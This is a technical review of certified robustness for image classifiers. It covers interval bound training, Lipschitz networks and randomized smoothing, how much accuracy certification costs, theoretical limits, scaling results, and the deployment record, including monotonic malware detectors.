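W stands for the layer's weights, b for its constants, and |W| for the weights with their minus signs removed. In the example, h₁ and h₂ have centres 1 and 2 and radii of 1. The margin has centre 2 − w and radius 1 + w, so its lower end is 1 − 2w, as before. The bound is loose because weights of opposite sign can cancel in the network, but in the second formula they always add to the radius.

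The calculation costs only about as much as running the network twice. It supplies a set of worst-case scores, with the correct label at the bottom of its range and every rival at the top of its own, and the training penalty becomes

κ × penalty on the real scores + (1 − κ) × penalty on the worst-case scores.

Interval training was unstable without a gradual schedule, so Gowal and colleagues started with κ = 1 and a radius of zero, then slowly lowered κ to 1/2 and increased the radius to its target. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they raised the best certified accuracy of a single network from 21.8% to 32.0%. They attributed this to networks adapting during training until the loose bound becomes tight.

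Adapting to interval bounds restricts the network. Mao and colleagues divided the radius of the best possible bound by that of the interval bound, so a ratio of 1 means the interval bound is as tight as possible. Earlier work had found that training reaches high ratios only by strongly constraining the weights. At small perturbation radii, the networks with the lowest ratios had the highest certified accuracy on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. At large radii, the ratios were much higher, and reducing them no longer reliably improved certified accuracy. Strong constraints therefore seem necessary only for large perturbations.

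Interval training also switches units off. A unit that outputs 0 across the whole perturbation set doesn't widen the interval, but it also doesn't help classify the image. This can't fully explain the lost accuracy, because on MNIST at radius 0.1, two newer training methods switched off more units than interval training and still had higher clean and certified accuracy.

### Tighter bounds often train worse networks

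If a loose bound distorts the network, training with a tighter one should distort it less. Jovanović and colleagues tested this by training the same small networks with five different bounds. They scored each bound's tightness by how much it could certify on an ordinary network. The last two columns give certified accuracy after training, in per cent.

| Bound used in training | Tightness | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
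|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 | out of memory |

Training with intervals, the loosest bound, produced the best network on both datasets. A tighter bound did better in only one test, by 0.7 points on a network that classifies pictures of clothing. According to *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024), training with intervals usually gives higher clean accuracy too.

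Training with a tighter bound can produce a worse network, which is a paradox because a tighter bound can't be worse in principle. If bound A certifies everything that bound B certifies, then the best network for B scores at least as well under A. Jovanović and colleagues state this as a theorem, and it implies that the problem is in the search for good weights. Training changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that currently reduces the penalty most, and this works well only if the penalty changes smoothly.

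Tighter bounds are often harder to train on. CROWN switches between two lower bounds for a relu unit whose input could be positive or negative, depending on which is likely to be tighter, and this can make the network's bound jump. In a minimal network that Jovanović and colleagues built, raising one weight just past 0 makes the lower bound drop from 1 to 0, and the slope just before the drop doesn't reveal it. Other tight bounds change smoothly but in a very complicated way, so training can easily get stuck. When the first layer's weights shift along a line, interval bounds follow straight segments, while DeepZ's bounds follow ratios of polynomials whose degree can reach 60,000 in a network with two relu layers of 100 units.

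Each of the four tighter bounds has at least one of these two defects. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the bounds also differ in other ways. Jovanović and colleagues also tried to fix the defects one at a time, but most fixes damaged some other property, and none of the modified bounds beat intervals. The 2024 work on loss smoothing tries to make tight bounds usable in training by smoothing the penalty itself. Mao and colleagues reviewed such attempts and still considered intervals the most effective bound for training.

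### Mixing attacks with interval bounds

Most of the later progress came from giving the interval bound less influence. Training on attacks can underestimate the worst-case loss, because an attack may miss the worst point in the perturbation set. Interval bounds overestimate that loss, so the newer methods combine the two to get an estimate in between. SABR computes intervals only for a small box around the point the attack found. TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and attacks for the rest. MTL-IBP trains on an adjustable weighted sum of the attack loss and the interval loss.

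None of these penalties is a sound bound on the worst case, so they can't certify robustness during training. The final guarantee still holds because a separate, sound verifier issues the certificates after training.

The two-unit network shows why giving interval bounds a small weight in training can be enough. Suppose training uses 95% of the true worst margin plus 5% of the interval bound, and both pictures must keep their labels when x moves by up to 1. The first picture then needs w below 1.45 and the second needs w above about 1.37, so w = 1.4 satisfies both. Interval bounds alone still couldn't certify that network, but a verifier that tracks x can. With equal weights, the first picture needs w below 1 and the second needs w above 5/3, so no value satisfies both.

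AD-CERT follows the same pattern. Melis and colleagues gave the interval penalty 1% of the weight on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 50% at 8/255. This helps explain why mixed penalties have improved results a lot at the small radius but only a little at the large one. On TinyImageNet, lowering the penalty's weight raised clean accuracy and accuracy under attack throughout. Certified accuracy rose at first, then collapsed because the network became too hard to verify.

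### Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing

The other two families of certified classifiers don't train on interval bounds, but they restrict the classifier in other ways.

For Lipschitz networks, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be much larger than the constant of the whole network. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave every distance unchanged, so the true constant is 1. But each layer doubles some distances, so each has a constant of 2. The product is 4, and the certified radius computed from it is a quarter of what it should be. Designers avoid this with orthogonal layers, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it.

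A network whose layers must preserve distances can compute fewer functions. Many image networks slide a small filter over each channel of the picture to combine neighbouring pixels, for example to blur them or detect an edge. Hu and colleagues proved that such a filter preserves all distances only if exactly one of its entries is non-zero, and that entry is 1 or −1. The filter can then only shift the picture, with or without reversing its sign. Their LipNeXt network therefore uses shifts to move information between pixels and orthogonal matrices to mix it.

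Lipschitz networks often underfit, meaning they do poorly even on their training images, partly because they have been small. Keeping their layers orthogonal took so much computation that most earlier networks had at most 32 million parameters. LipNeXt's gains at one to two billion parameters suggest that some of the underfitting came from small size rather than from the Lipschitz constraint itself.

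Randomized smoothing places no constraint on the network's layers, but it loses accuracy because the network has to recognise objects through noise that hides details an ordinary classifier could use. Noise of standard deviation 0.5 certifies a radius of 0.64 when 90% of the noisy copies receive the winning label, but it moves a CIFAR-10 picture by a distance of about 28, more than forty times that radius. With half as much noise, 99.5% of the copies must receive the winning label to certify the same radius.

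The smoothing formula can also understate a classifier's robustness. It uses only the winning label's frequency, so the radius it gives must be safe for every classifier with that frequency, including the most fragile one.

### How the loss divides

Comparing three networks with the same seven-layer architecture lets us divide the accuracy loss for conventional networks into parts. Mao and colleagues trained the first normally, and it labels 91.27% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Melis and colleagues trained the other two, a teacher trained only on attacks and a certified student trained with AD-CERT to imitate the teacher. The perturbation limit is 8/255.

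| Network | Clean | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.27 | – | – |
| Trained on attacks (teacher) | 73.55 | 41.99 | about 0 |
| Certified (student) | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |

The total clean-accuracy loss is 37.6 points, of which 17.7 come from learning to resist attacks and 19.9 from becoming certifiable. The second step produced proofs for about 36% of the images, but the certified network is slightly easier to attack than its teacher. The corresponding figure for the teacher, "about 0", rests on only ten images, so the true figure could be several per cent or more, but it is certainly far below the teacher's accuracy under attack.

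How the accuracy loss divides between resisting attacks and becoming certifiable depends on the teacher. Melis and colleagues tried four, with clean accuracies between 73.55% and 78.95%, and chose the one in the table because its student had the highest certified accuracy. Across the four, resisting attacks lowers clean accuracy by 12.3 to 17.7 points, and becoming certifiable lowers it by another 19.9 to 25.5. The students' clean accuracies all lie between 53.2% and 53.9%, so a more accurate teacher did not produce a more accurate student. One teacher and its student have nearly the same accuracy under attack, 35.93% and 35.95%, but the student's clean accuracy is 25.5 points lower.

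Another experiment in the same paper points to the interval penalty as the cause. A student trained to imitate its teacher without the penalty had a clean accuracy of 77.08%, while a student of the same teacher trained with the penalty had 53.49%. Random variation is much too small to explain the difference, since three AD-CERT runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.09 points.

The same calculation for the other tests gives certification a larger share of a smaller loss.

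| Test | Ordinary | Trained on attacks | Certified | Lost to resisting attacks | Lost to becoming certifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50 | 99.47 | 99.25 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50 | 99.43 | 98.85 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27 | 88.67 | 79.21 | 2.60 | 9.46 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27 | 73.55 | 53.69 | 17.72 | 19.86 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96 | 46.78 | 40.06 | 1.18 | 6.72 |

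Certification accounts for 78% of the accuracy loss for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 85% for TinyImageNet. Resisting attacks causes nearly as much loss as certification only at 8/255. Even that result applies to one small network and its training data, and larger attack-trained networks lose much less accuracy. How much of this loss is unavoidable for any classifier depends on the data.

Most of the accuracy lost to certification at 8/255 was on fragile images, which a model labels correctly until they are attacked. These make up 31.6% of the test images for the teacher and 17.0% for the student. This net drop accounts for about 14.6 of the 19.9 points lost in the second step. The loss still matters to a user who never faces an attacker, because the teacher labelled those images correctly.

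Verification itself loses little accuracy, since even a perfect verifier would add less than a point to the student's certified accuracy at 8/255. The bound is far too loose for the teacher but nearly tight for the student, because training changed the student to fit it. Most of the accuracy lost to certification was lost in that training, which lowered clean accuracy by 20 to 25 points.

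## Can the loss be removed, or is some of it unavoidable?

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about ten points of robust accuracy look impossible to recover, because changes of that size would make people label some pictures differently. Most of the rest of the loss seems to come from a shortage of data and computing power, and from training networks to suit loose bounds. Some theorists argue that accuracy and robustness conflict in the data itself, while others argue that both are achievable at once on benchmark photographs.

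### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task that no classifier can solve both accurately and robustly. Each input has a label, +1 or −1, and a list of numerical features. The first feature equals the label 95% of the time. The others are random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, whose mean is slightly above zero for one label and slightly below for the other.

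Suppose there are 10,000 of these weak features, with means of +0.03 or −0.03. Each one is almost useless alone, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it has the correct sign 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can flip the weak features' means from +0.03 to −0.03, so that their average almost always gives the wrong label. The first feature, whose size is 1, barely changes.

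A cleverer classifier can't avoid this loss, as a count of 1,000 inputs shows. In about 50 of them, the first feature and the average disagree, and the average is right. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most 10 mistakes, so it can follow the first feature in at most 10 of those 50 cases, or one in five. After the attack, the two disagree in 950 cases, and the first feature is right. These inputs look just like the original 50, so the classifier still follows the first feature at most one time in five and labels at most 190 correctly. In the remaining 50, every feature gives the wrong label.

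In this task, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%. A classifier that uses only the first feature gets 95% on both clean and attacked inputs. Robustness therefore lowers clean accuracy by about five points, and more training data would not help.

Photographs contain faint features of this kind. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, ranked the directions in which CIFAR-10 pictures vary by how much of the variation each holds. The directions after the first 512 hold only about 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network given only those directions labelled about 85% of test pictures correctly. The last 1,024 directions hold 0.02%, and a network using only those still reached 39%, against 10% for guessing. A robust classifier can't rely on such faint signals because a small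 change can erase them. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, accuracy and robustness conflict because the stronger features are insufficient on their own, and these experiments don't show that this is true of photographs.

### A ceiling from ambiguous pictures

Zhang and Sun (2024) argue in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* that real photographs impose a limit too. Some fit more than one label, such as a photo that looks like a cat but may show a dog from behind. Statisticians call the lowest error rate any classifier could reach the Bayes error.

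Requiring robustness can raise the lowest possible error. Imagine pictures spread evenly along a line from −10 to 10, with cats below 0 and dogs above. A classifier that splits the line at 0 is always right. But if an attacker can move each picture by up to 1 (a radius of 1), any picture between −1 and 1 can be pushed across the split. Moving the split doesn't help, so at most 90% of the pictures can keep the right label under attack.

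Zhang and Sun estimate how the pictures in each class are distributed, blur that distribution by the radius, and calculate how many pictures end up too close to another class. For CIFAR-10 at a per-value radius of 2/255, they estimate that certified accuracy can't exceed 67.49%. AD-CERT certifies 65.08% at the same radius. If the estimate is right, certified training can improve on that by only about 2.4 points.

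The method gives plausible results on Moons, an artificial dataset with two features and a known distribution. The ceiling there is 85.72%, and a certified network reached 84.24%. The CIFAR-10 figure is much less reliable. Nobody knows the distribution of CIFAR-10 pictures, so Zhang and Sun approximate it by spreading each known picture into a small cloud. In 3,072 dimensions the pictures are so sparse that the estimated overlap between classes depends heavily on how wide the clouds are.

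The formula also appears to count the radius twice, because it applies the robustness requirement to pictures it has already blurred by the radius. Suppose two classes have one possible picture each, 2.5 apart on a line, and the radius is 1. A classifier that splits the line halfway between them is perfectly accurate and robust, but the formula gives an unavoidable error of 25%.

Attack-trained networks already seem to exceed the ceiling. The most robust one in Bunzel's survey has 75.28% attacked accuracy at 8/255, and any picture that is robust at 8/255 is also robust at 2/255. The ceiling could be right only if at least a tenth of the pictures that this network seems to defend are vulnerable to changes that known attacks miss.

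A weaker guarantee would allow a higher maximum accuracy. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) studies classifiers that must be right on most altered versions of a picture instead of all of them. Their maximum accuracy corresponds to that of a strict guarantee with a much smaller radius.

### Smoothing gets harder in larger pictures

Randomized smoothing has a separate problem when the attack limit applies to each value in the picture. Its certified radius, σ × Φ⁻¹(p), is a Euclidean distance that doesn't depend on the number of values, d. But an attacker who changes every value by ε moves the picture a Euclidean distance of ε√d. To cover that attack, the noise level σ must grow in proportion to √d.

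On CIFAR-10, covering every change of up to 8/255 per pixel value takes a Euclidean radius of 1.74. If 90% of the noisy copies receive the winning label, the noise's standard deviation σ must be 1.36, which is more than the whole range from black to white. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so covering even 4/255 takes a radius of 6.1 and a σ of 4.75. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies received the same label, σ would have to be 1.6.

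A classifier can remove some of this noise by averaging neighbouring pixels. Averaging blocks of 7 by 7 pixels reduces the noise from 4.75 to 0.68, but it also shrinks the photograph to 32 by 32 pixels, the size of a CIFAR-10 picture. CIFAR-10 would need the same noise at 4/255, so the classifier loses most of the benefit of higher resolution. This calculation is for normally distributed noise, and the formula is different for other kinds.

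### Benchmark photographs lie far apart

The opposing argument starts from *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020), which measured the smallest distance between pictures of different classes in four datasets. The distance is the largest difference in any single pixel value, and the table gives it in brightness steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Dataset | Usual radius | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
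|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5 | 188 | 207 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 56 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 | 24 | 28 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 46 | 57 |

If pictures of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than r. It chooses the class nearest to the picture. A cat picture changed by less than r is still less than r from the cats and more than r from every other class. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, or 27/255, more than three times the usual radius of 8/255.

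This classifier's robustness can also be proved, because moving an image by some distance changes its distance to any class by at most that amount. Certified networks rely on this Lipschitz property. In principle, then, neither robustness nor certification has to lower accuracy on these datasets.

Tsipras and colleagues' task doesn't contradict this theorem, because its features come from normal distributions, which have no limits, so the classes overlap. Classes of photographs might also overlap outside the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples rather than full distributions, and they excluded a few duplicate and noisy pictures from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. They argue that very similar pictures of different classes are too rare to matter for test accuracy.

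### Why existence is not enough

The nearest-class rule requires every picture that could belong to each class. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, and a new picture of a cat may be far from all the cats among them. Prach and Lampert proved that, with enough training pictures, choosing the label of the nearest one gives at least 99% robust accuracy. Their formula for a sufficient number is 37 × (1/r)^d, with 1/r rounded up, which comes to 37 × 10^3072 for CIFAR-10 using Yang and colleagues' distance. Fewer may be enough, since photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images.

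For some tasks, though, no learning method can produce a robust classifier with a realistic amount of data. Prach and Lampert constructed one in which every input has 22 features, each +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination. A final, very faint feature gives the label directly. An ordinary classifier can read the faint feature and is always right. A robust classifier can't use it, because an attacker can erase it, so it has to learn the arbitrary rule.

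There are 2^22 combinations, or about 4.2 million. A learner with 50,000 examples has seen at most 1.2% of them and must guess the rest, so its robust accuracy averages at most 50.6%. Accurate classification is easy, and a perfect robust classifier exists, but robust classification is nearly impossible to learn from 50,000 examples. Enough data would solve the problem, unlike in Tsipras and colleagues' task.

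CIFAR-10 behaves somewhat like this. When Prach and Lampert trained certified networks on parts of the dataset with computation held fixed, each doubling of the data added about five points of certified accuracy. Extra computation on the same data helped much less, and its benefit levelled off. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, robustly trained networks did much better on their training images than on new ones, which also suggests that data was the constraint.

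Limits on what Lipschitz networks can compute don't seem to explain their lower accuracy on CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert trained one that had almost perfect certified accuracy on its training pictures, even at radius 1, but did much worse on test pictures. They also built a Lipschitz architecture that reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy at 36/255, depending on the training penalty. The Lipschitz constraint limits how far the top label's score can be above the others, but clean accuracy depends only on which label scores highest.

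### What more data and larger networks recover

The LipNeXt experiments allow a closer look at data and size on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give certified accuracy at each Euclidean radius.

| Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| 256 million | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
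| 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Without generated images, the larger network had higher clean accuracy but lower certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a network trained on too little data is robust on its training images but not on new ones. Adding generated images to the same network's training data raised certified accuracy by 6.0 points at 36/255 and 11.6 points at 108/255. Doubling the network again then raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points, but raised certified accuracy at the two larger radii by less than one point. In these experiments, more data mainly improved robustness, while a larger network mainly improved clean accuracy.

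Network size matters more on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained networks of different shapes on 400 randomly chosen classes and certified them at a Euclidean radius of 1.

| Layers | Width | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,024 | 40.5 | 22.9 |
| 32 | 2,048 | 45.8 | 26.2 |
| 32 | 4,096 | 51.7 | 30.0 |
| 8 | 2,048 | 30.7 | 22.4 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 43.5 | 24.7 |
| 64 | 2,048 | 47.0 | 26.9 |
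| 128 | 2,048 | 47.5 | 26.8 |

Widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 multiplied its parameters by 16, to about a billion. Each doubling of the parameters added 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of slowing. The gains from adding layers shrank much sooner. Going from 32 to 128 layers added only 0.6 points, and 32 layers gave the best results of the five depths tried at a billion parameters.

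These gains are steady, but at 1.8 points per doubling, raising certified accuracy from 30% to 50% would take a network about 2,000 times as large, if the trend continued that far. The certification gap grew with width, from 17.6 to 21.7 points. On the full ImageNet dataset, going from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points of certified accuracy at radius 1 and 0.9 points at 36/255. Training an earlier network, BRONet, with generated images raised its clean accuracy and its certified accuracy at 36/255 by about three points each.

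Researchers know more about how attack-trained networks scale. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 pictures, with attacks of up to 8/255. They fitted the results to a formula:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The loss is a penalty for errors on test pictures, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink towards zero as networks and datasets grow, but E remains. B and E depend on how closely the generated pictures resemble real ones. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, even with perfect generated pictures and unlimited computation.

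The study's best network reached 74%, using 300 million generated images and more than 10^21 calculations. Matching human performance would take an estimated 10^30 calculations, about a billion times as many. That much computation will remain out of reach unless training methods improve.

Bartoldson and colleagues had people label pictures that had fooled the best network, and estimated from the results that human accuracy under these attacks is also about 90%. Roughly a tenth of the attacked pictures no longer fit their original labels. In one example, people no longer agreed that an altered picture of a horse showed a horse. The study's estimate is close to the formula's, which supports the 90% figure, but the study was small.

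This result is compatible with the measurements by Yang and colleagues, who compared photographs in the datasets. An altered picture of a horse can look like a deer without being close to any existing photograph of a deer. A classifier that still called the picture a horse would count as robust, but it would disagree with people.

Newer scaling results are weaker evidence about worst-case robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that a tenfold increase in parameters lowers the average success rate of attacks by 13.4 points. That average covers random noise, masks, and common image corruptions, which networks can resist while still failing against an attacker who searches for the worst change.

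### How much of the loss looks unavoidable

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, these results allow a rough division of the missing robust accuracy. SortNet, the best certified network at this radius, certifies 40.4% of test images, which leaves about 60 points missing:

- About 10 points look unavoidable, because the altered pictures no longer fit their labels.
- About 15 points separate the best attack-trained network, at 75.3%, from the 90% plateau. More data and computation would recover them only at an enormous price.
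- About 35 points separate the attack-trained network from SortNet. They reflect the need for a proof, and perhaps differences in size and training data.

The boundary between the last two groups is uncertain. If better attacks lowered the 75.3% figure, some of the 35 points would move to the group above.

Less of the loss in clean accuracy looks unavoidable. A classifier can still label an original picture correctly even if an attack can change what the picture appears to show. SortNet's clean accuracy is 44.7 points below that of the best ordinary classifier, while the most robust attack-trained network is only 5.9 points below. Two of the robust networks in Bunzel's survey beat ordinary networks of matching architecture by 0.4 points each, though extra training data may account for that. On this evidence, robustness itself accounts for at most about 6 of the 45 points. Yang and colleagues'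 theorem suggests that even those 6 could disappear with better training.

Results for small Euclidean changes support this. At 36/255 on CIFAR-10, the best certified network of 2021 in Hu and colleagues' comparison had a clean accuracy 23.2 points below that of the best ordinary classifier. In 2026 the difference was 6.8 points. Larger networks, generated images and better training removed about 70% of the loss in five years.

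The loss on ImageNet can't be divided in a similar way. LipNeXt was still improving with width at the largest size tested, and Hu and colleagues have not yet trained it on large collections of captioned images. Its 34-point loss at 36/255 could therefore shrink a lot or very little.

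## Have certified classifiers been used in practice?

No company seems to have publicly described a certified image classifier in commercial service. Mangal and colleagues, who defend certification, conceded in 2023 that few people had adopted certified defences and that practitioners still deployed models that adversarial examples can fool. Lost accuracy may be one reason, but certificates can also take too much computing time and may not cover the attacks that users face. Only lost accuracy is relevant to the argument from precedent that a system with proofs will do its job less well.

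The public record may understate how much companies use certified classifiers. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, points out that companies have strong reasons to protect their models and little reason to publish how they do it. A shortage of research is unlikely to explain why so few uses are publicly known. Zhang sorted the papers cited by 16 reviews of AI security into attacks and defences. Eleven of the reviews cited more attacks than defences, but the review of certified robustness did not.

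### A deployed classifier with a guarantee

In the closest documented case, the classifier sorts software files instead of images. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) describes each file by yes-or-no features, such as whether it imports a certain library or deletes a certain file. A malware author can easily add features, for example by importing unused libraries. Removing a feature is harder, because the malware may need it to work.

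Incer and colleagues therefore trained a classifier whose suspicion score can never fall when a feature changes from no to yes. If it flags a file, it also flags every version made by adding features. This proves robustness over a perturbation set that has no radius, because the attacker can add any number of features. The proof follows from how the classifier is built, so no verifier has to check each file.

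The guarantee made the classifier less effective. Incer and colleagues had to drop five of the 13 categories of features that an earlier malware classifier used, including the internet addresses a program contacts, because attackers can freely change features in these categories. In tests on more than a million files, the secure classifier caught 62% of the malware with a false-alarm rate of 1%. An unrestricted classifier caught about 13% more, which Incer and colleagues call "the cost of security".

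Microsoft put models of this kind into its antivirus service in late 2018. It acknowledged in a 2019 post that they detect less malware overall than its ordinary models. It runs three of them beside the ordinary models and combines the results. One of the three protects an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model catches. This is Microsoft's own account, but it shows that a loss of accuracy doesn't always prevent deployment. The guarantee covered something that attackers really do, and customers kept the ordinary models.

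The same post also shows how a guarantee can miss a real threat. Incer and colleagues kept digital signatures as a feature because they expected malware authors to struggle to get a trusted organisation to sign their files. Microsoft describes several malware families with valid signatures, which attackers often obtained by impersonating legitimate businesses, so its own models ignore signatures.

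Image classifiers can't use this arrangement directly. If a certified classifier labels the images it can certify and an ordinary classifier labels the rest, an attacker could make a small change that removes the certificate, and would then only have to fool the ordinary classifier. By contrast, adding features to a malware file can't switch off the alarm.

### The computing cost of a certificate

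Some certificates take too long to compute for many uses. Mangal and colleagues cite a 2021 competition in which leading verifiers took up to five minutes per picture on a small attack-trained network and still reached a decision on at most 80% of pictures. Randomized smoothing works on large networks but has to run the network many times per picture. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) write that it often takes too much computation for deployment. They compared the computation it needs with that of other methods on ImageNet at a Euclidean radius of 0.14.

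| Method | Network runs per picture | Certified | Certified with the correct label | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 2,000 | 70.06 | 56.08 | each picture |
| Lipschitz network (2023) | 1 | – | 35.0 | each picture |
| Proxy alone | 51 | 56.11 | – | the average over pictures |
| Proxy, then smoothing if it rejects | 829 | 72.35 | – | the average over pictures |

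At 2,000 runs of the classifier per picture, a camera that takes 30 pictures a second would need 60,000 runs a second. For a single medical scan, 2,000 runs might be acceptable.

The proxy is Zargarbashi and colleagues' own method, which replaces the smoothing certificate with a quick test, such as whether the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using a sample of ordinary pictures, so that on average at most 5% of future inputs pass the test after an attacker has changed their label. The proxy uses 50 of its 51 runs to choose the label and one for the certificate.

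This saving comes from a weaker guarantee. The 5% limit is an average over pictures, so it doesn't hold for any particular picture or category. The failures could all fall in one category, which an attacker might target. The limit also assumes that the sample resembles the pictures the system will later receive.

Lipschitz networks need only one run per picture, so computing time can't explain why nobody seems to use them. Their certified accuracy, however, is 21 points lower than that of smoothing. The comparison is rough, because the two methods use different networks and smoothing has a small chance of error, but it suggests that users can save computing time by accepting lower accuracy. This makes it hard to tell whether computing time or accuracy is the main obstacle, since a user who rejects smoothing because it takes too long might also reject a Lipschitz network because it certifies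 too few pictures.

### What a certificate leaves open

Mangal and colleagues distinguish two ways of using certificates after training. Developers can measure certified accuracy on test images before release. They can also check each image the classifier receives after release, and give a label only when the check succeeds.

Mangal and colleagues conclude that when a classifier checks every picture it receives, a picture with a certificate is not an adversarial example. If an attacker has altered the picture by at most the radius, the original lies within the radius of the certified picture, so the classifier must give both the same label.

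That conclusion depends on the attacker staying within the limit. Imagine again that pictures lie along a line, with cats below 0 and dogs above, and that the classifier splits the line at 0 and certifies a radius of 1. If an attacker moves a cat from −0.5 to 0.4, the picture is too close to the split for a certificate. If the attacker moves it to 1.5, the classifier labels it a dog and certifies that label. The certificate is valid, because every picture within 1 of the altered one gets the label "dog". But it doesn't prove that the picture shows a dog or that nobody has tampered with it.

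An attacker can alter a photograph beyond the certified limit without making an obvious change. Standard ImageNet attack tests allow changes of 4/255 per pixel value, a Euclidean distance of up to about 6, while LipNeXt's certificates cover at most 1.

A missing certificate is just as hard to interpret. In the example, a picture at 0.4 could be a cat that an attacker has moved or an unaltered dog that lies near the split. The classifier refuses both, so a security team can't tell from its refusals which pictures an attacker has altered. Mangal and colleagues add that an attacker can make the system reject useful pictures by changing them slightly.

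Classifiers can also certify wrong labels when nobody has attacked them. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' experiment, smoothing certified 70.06% of the test images, but only 56.08% were both certified and correctly labelled. About one in five certificates therefore guaranteed the stability of a wrong label.

People who hear that a classifier has "guaranteed" robustness may expect much more than this. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020), which introduced a certification method, warns that even a partial guarantee like its own could lead people to adopt neural networks too early in self-driving cars and air traffic control, where robustness problems hold back their use. The networks would still have other defects, such as unreliable accuracy on unfamiliar data, so certification would then increase the use of unsafe systems.

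Buyers also have no simple way to compare certificates. One product might cover a per-value change of 2/255, another a Euclidean change of 0.5 with 99.9% confidence, and a third only the average picture. A hospital or a car maker can't tell from any of these figures which attacks the product would stop.

### Do the guarantees match real attacks?

Many attacks on real systems aren't limited to small changes. Mangal and colleagues collect examples, including eyeglasses and T-shirts that defeat facial recognition, and patches that make a car's software read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A sticker that covers 5% of a 224 by 224 photograph and shifts the values there by half the brightness range changes the picture by a Euclidean distance of about 43, more than 40 times the largest radius in the LipNeXt experiments.

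Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the complaint that the usual limits assume an attacker who is too weak in one way and too strong in another. Real attackers don't have to keep their changes small, but outside a computer, few of them can change every pixel.

Mangal and colleagues argue that robustness to small changes is a minimum requirement. A classifier that changes its label because of meaningless noise is relying on something no person would accept as a reason for the label. Larger networks don't fix this by themselves, since the largest image classifiers could still be fooled when they wrote. They also argue that methods for small changes can be adapted to some larger ones. A rotation changes almost every pixel, but a single angle describes it, so a verifier can bound the angle instead of the pixels.

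They doubt that anyone can do much better than a distance limit, which is a crude measure of similarity but can be used in a proof. One alternative is to have a second neural network judge whether two pictures show the same thing, and to prove that the label stays the same for all pictures it judges similar. But an attacker could then fool both networks at once, which would make the proof worthless.

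Certificates also end the cycle in which new attacks break each new defence. This is an advantage over attack-trained networks, but it matters only to users who worry about attacks within the certified radius.

Despite the accuracy lost in benchmark results of the time, Mangal and colleagues expect Lipschitz training to keep narrowing the loss. They build on Yang and colleagues' theorem about well-separated classes. They concede that a classifier that can also be certified with little compute may need a larger network than one that is merely robust, and that training may not find such a classifier. The later gains of Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 fit their prediction, although a large loss remains on ImageNet.

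They also argue that robustness can make a larger system safer, citing work on machines that perceive their surroundings with cameras. In that work, more accurate perception led to stronger proofs about the whole system. That result could also count against certified classifiers, because a certified network that misreads more ordinary pictures could weaken the proof about the whole system.

### What practitioners say about attacks

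Surveys suggest that many organisations saw little need for any such defence. In the interviews for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), all 28 organisations said the security of their AI systems mattered to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst worried more about fraudulent emails and ordinary malware, and said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed that popular software libraries already protected their models, and one respondent expected the cloud provider to deal with the problem. People who believe this won't look for a certified classifier, however accurate it is.

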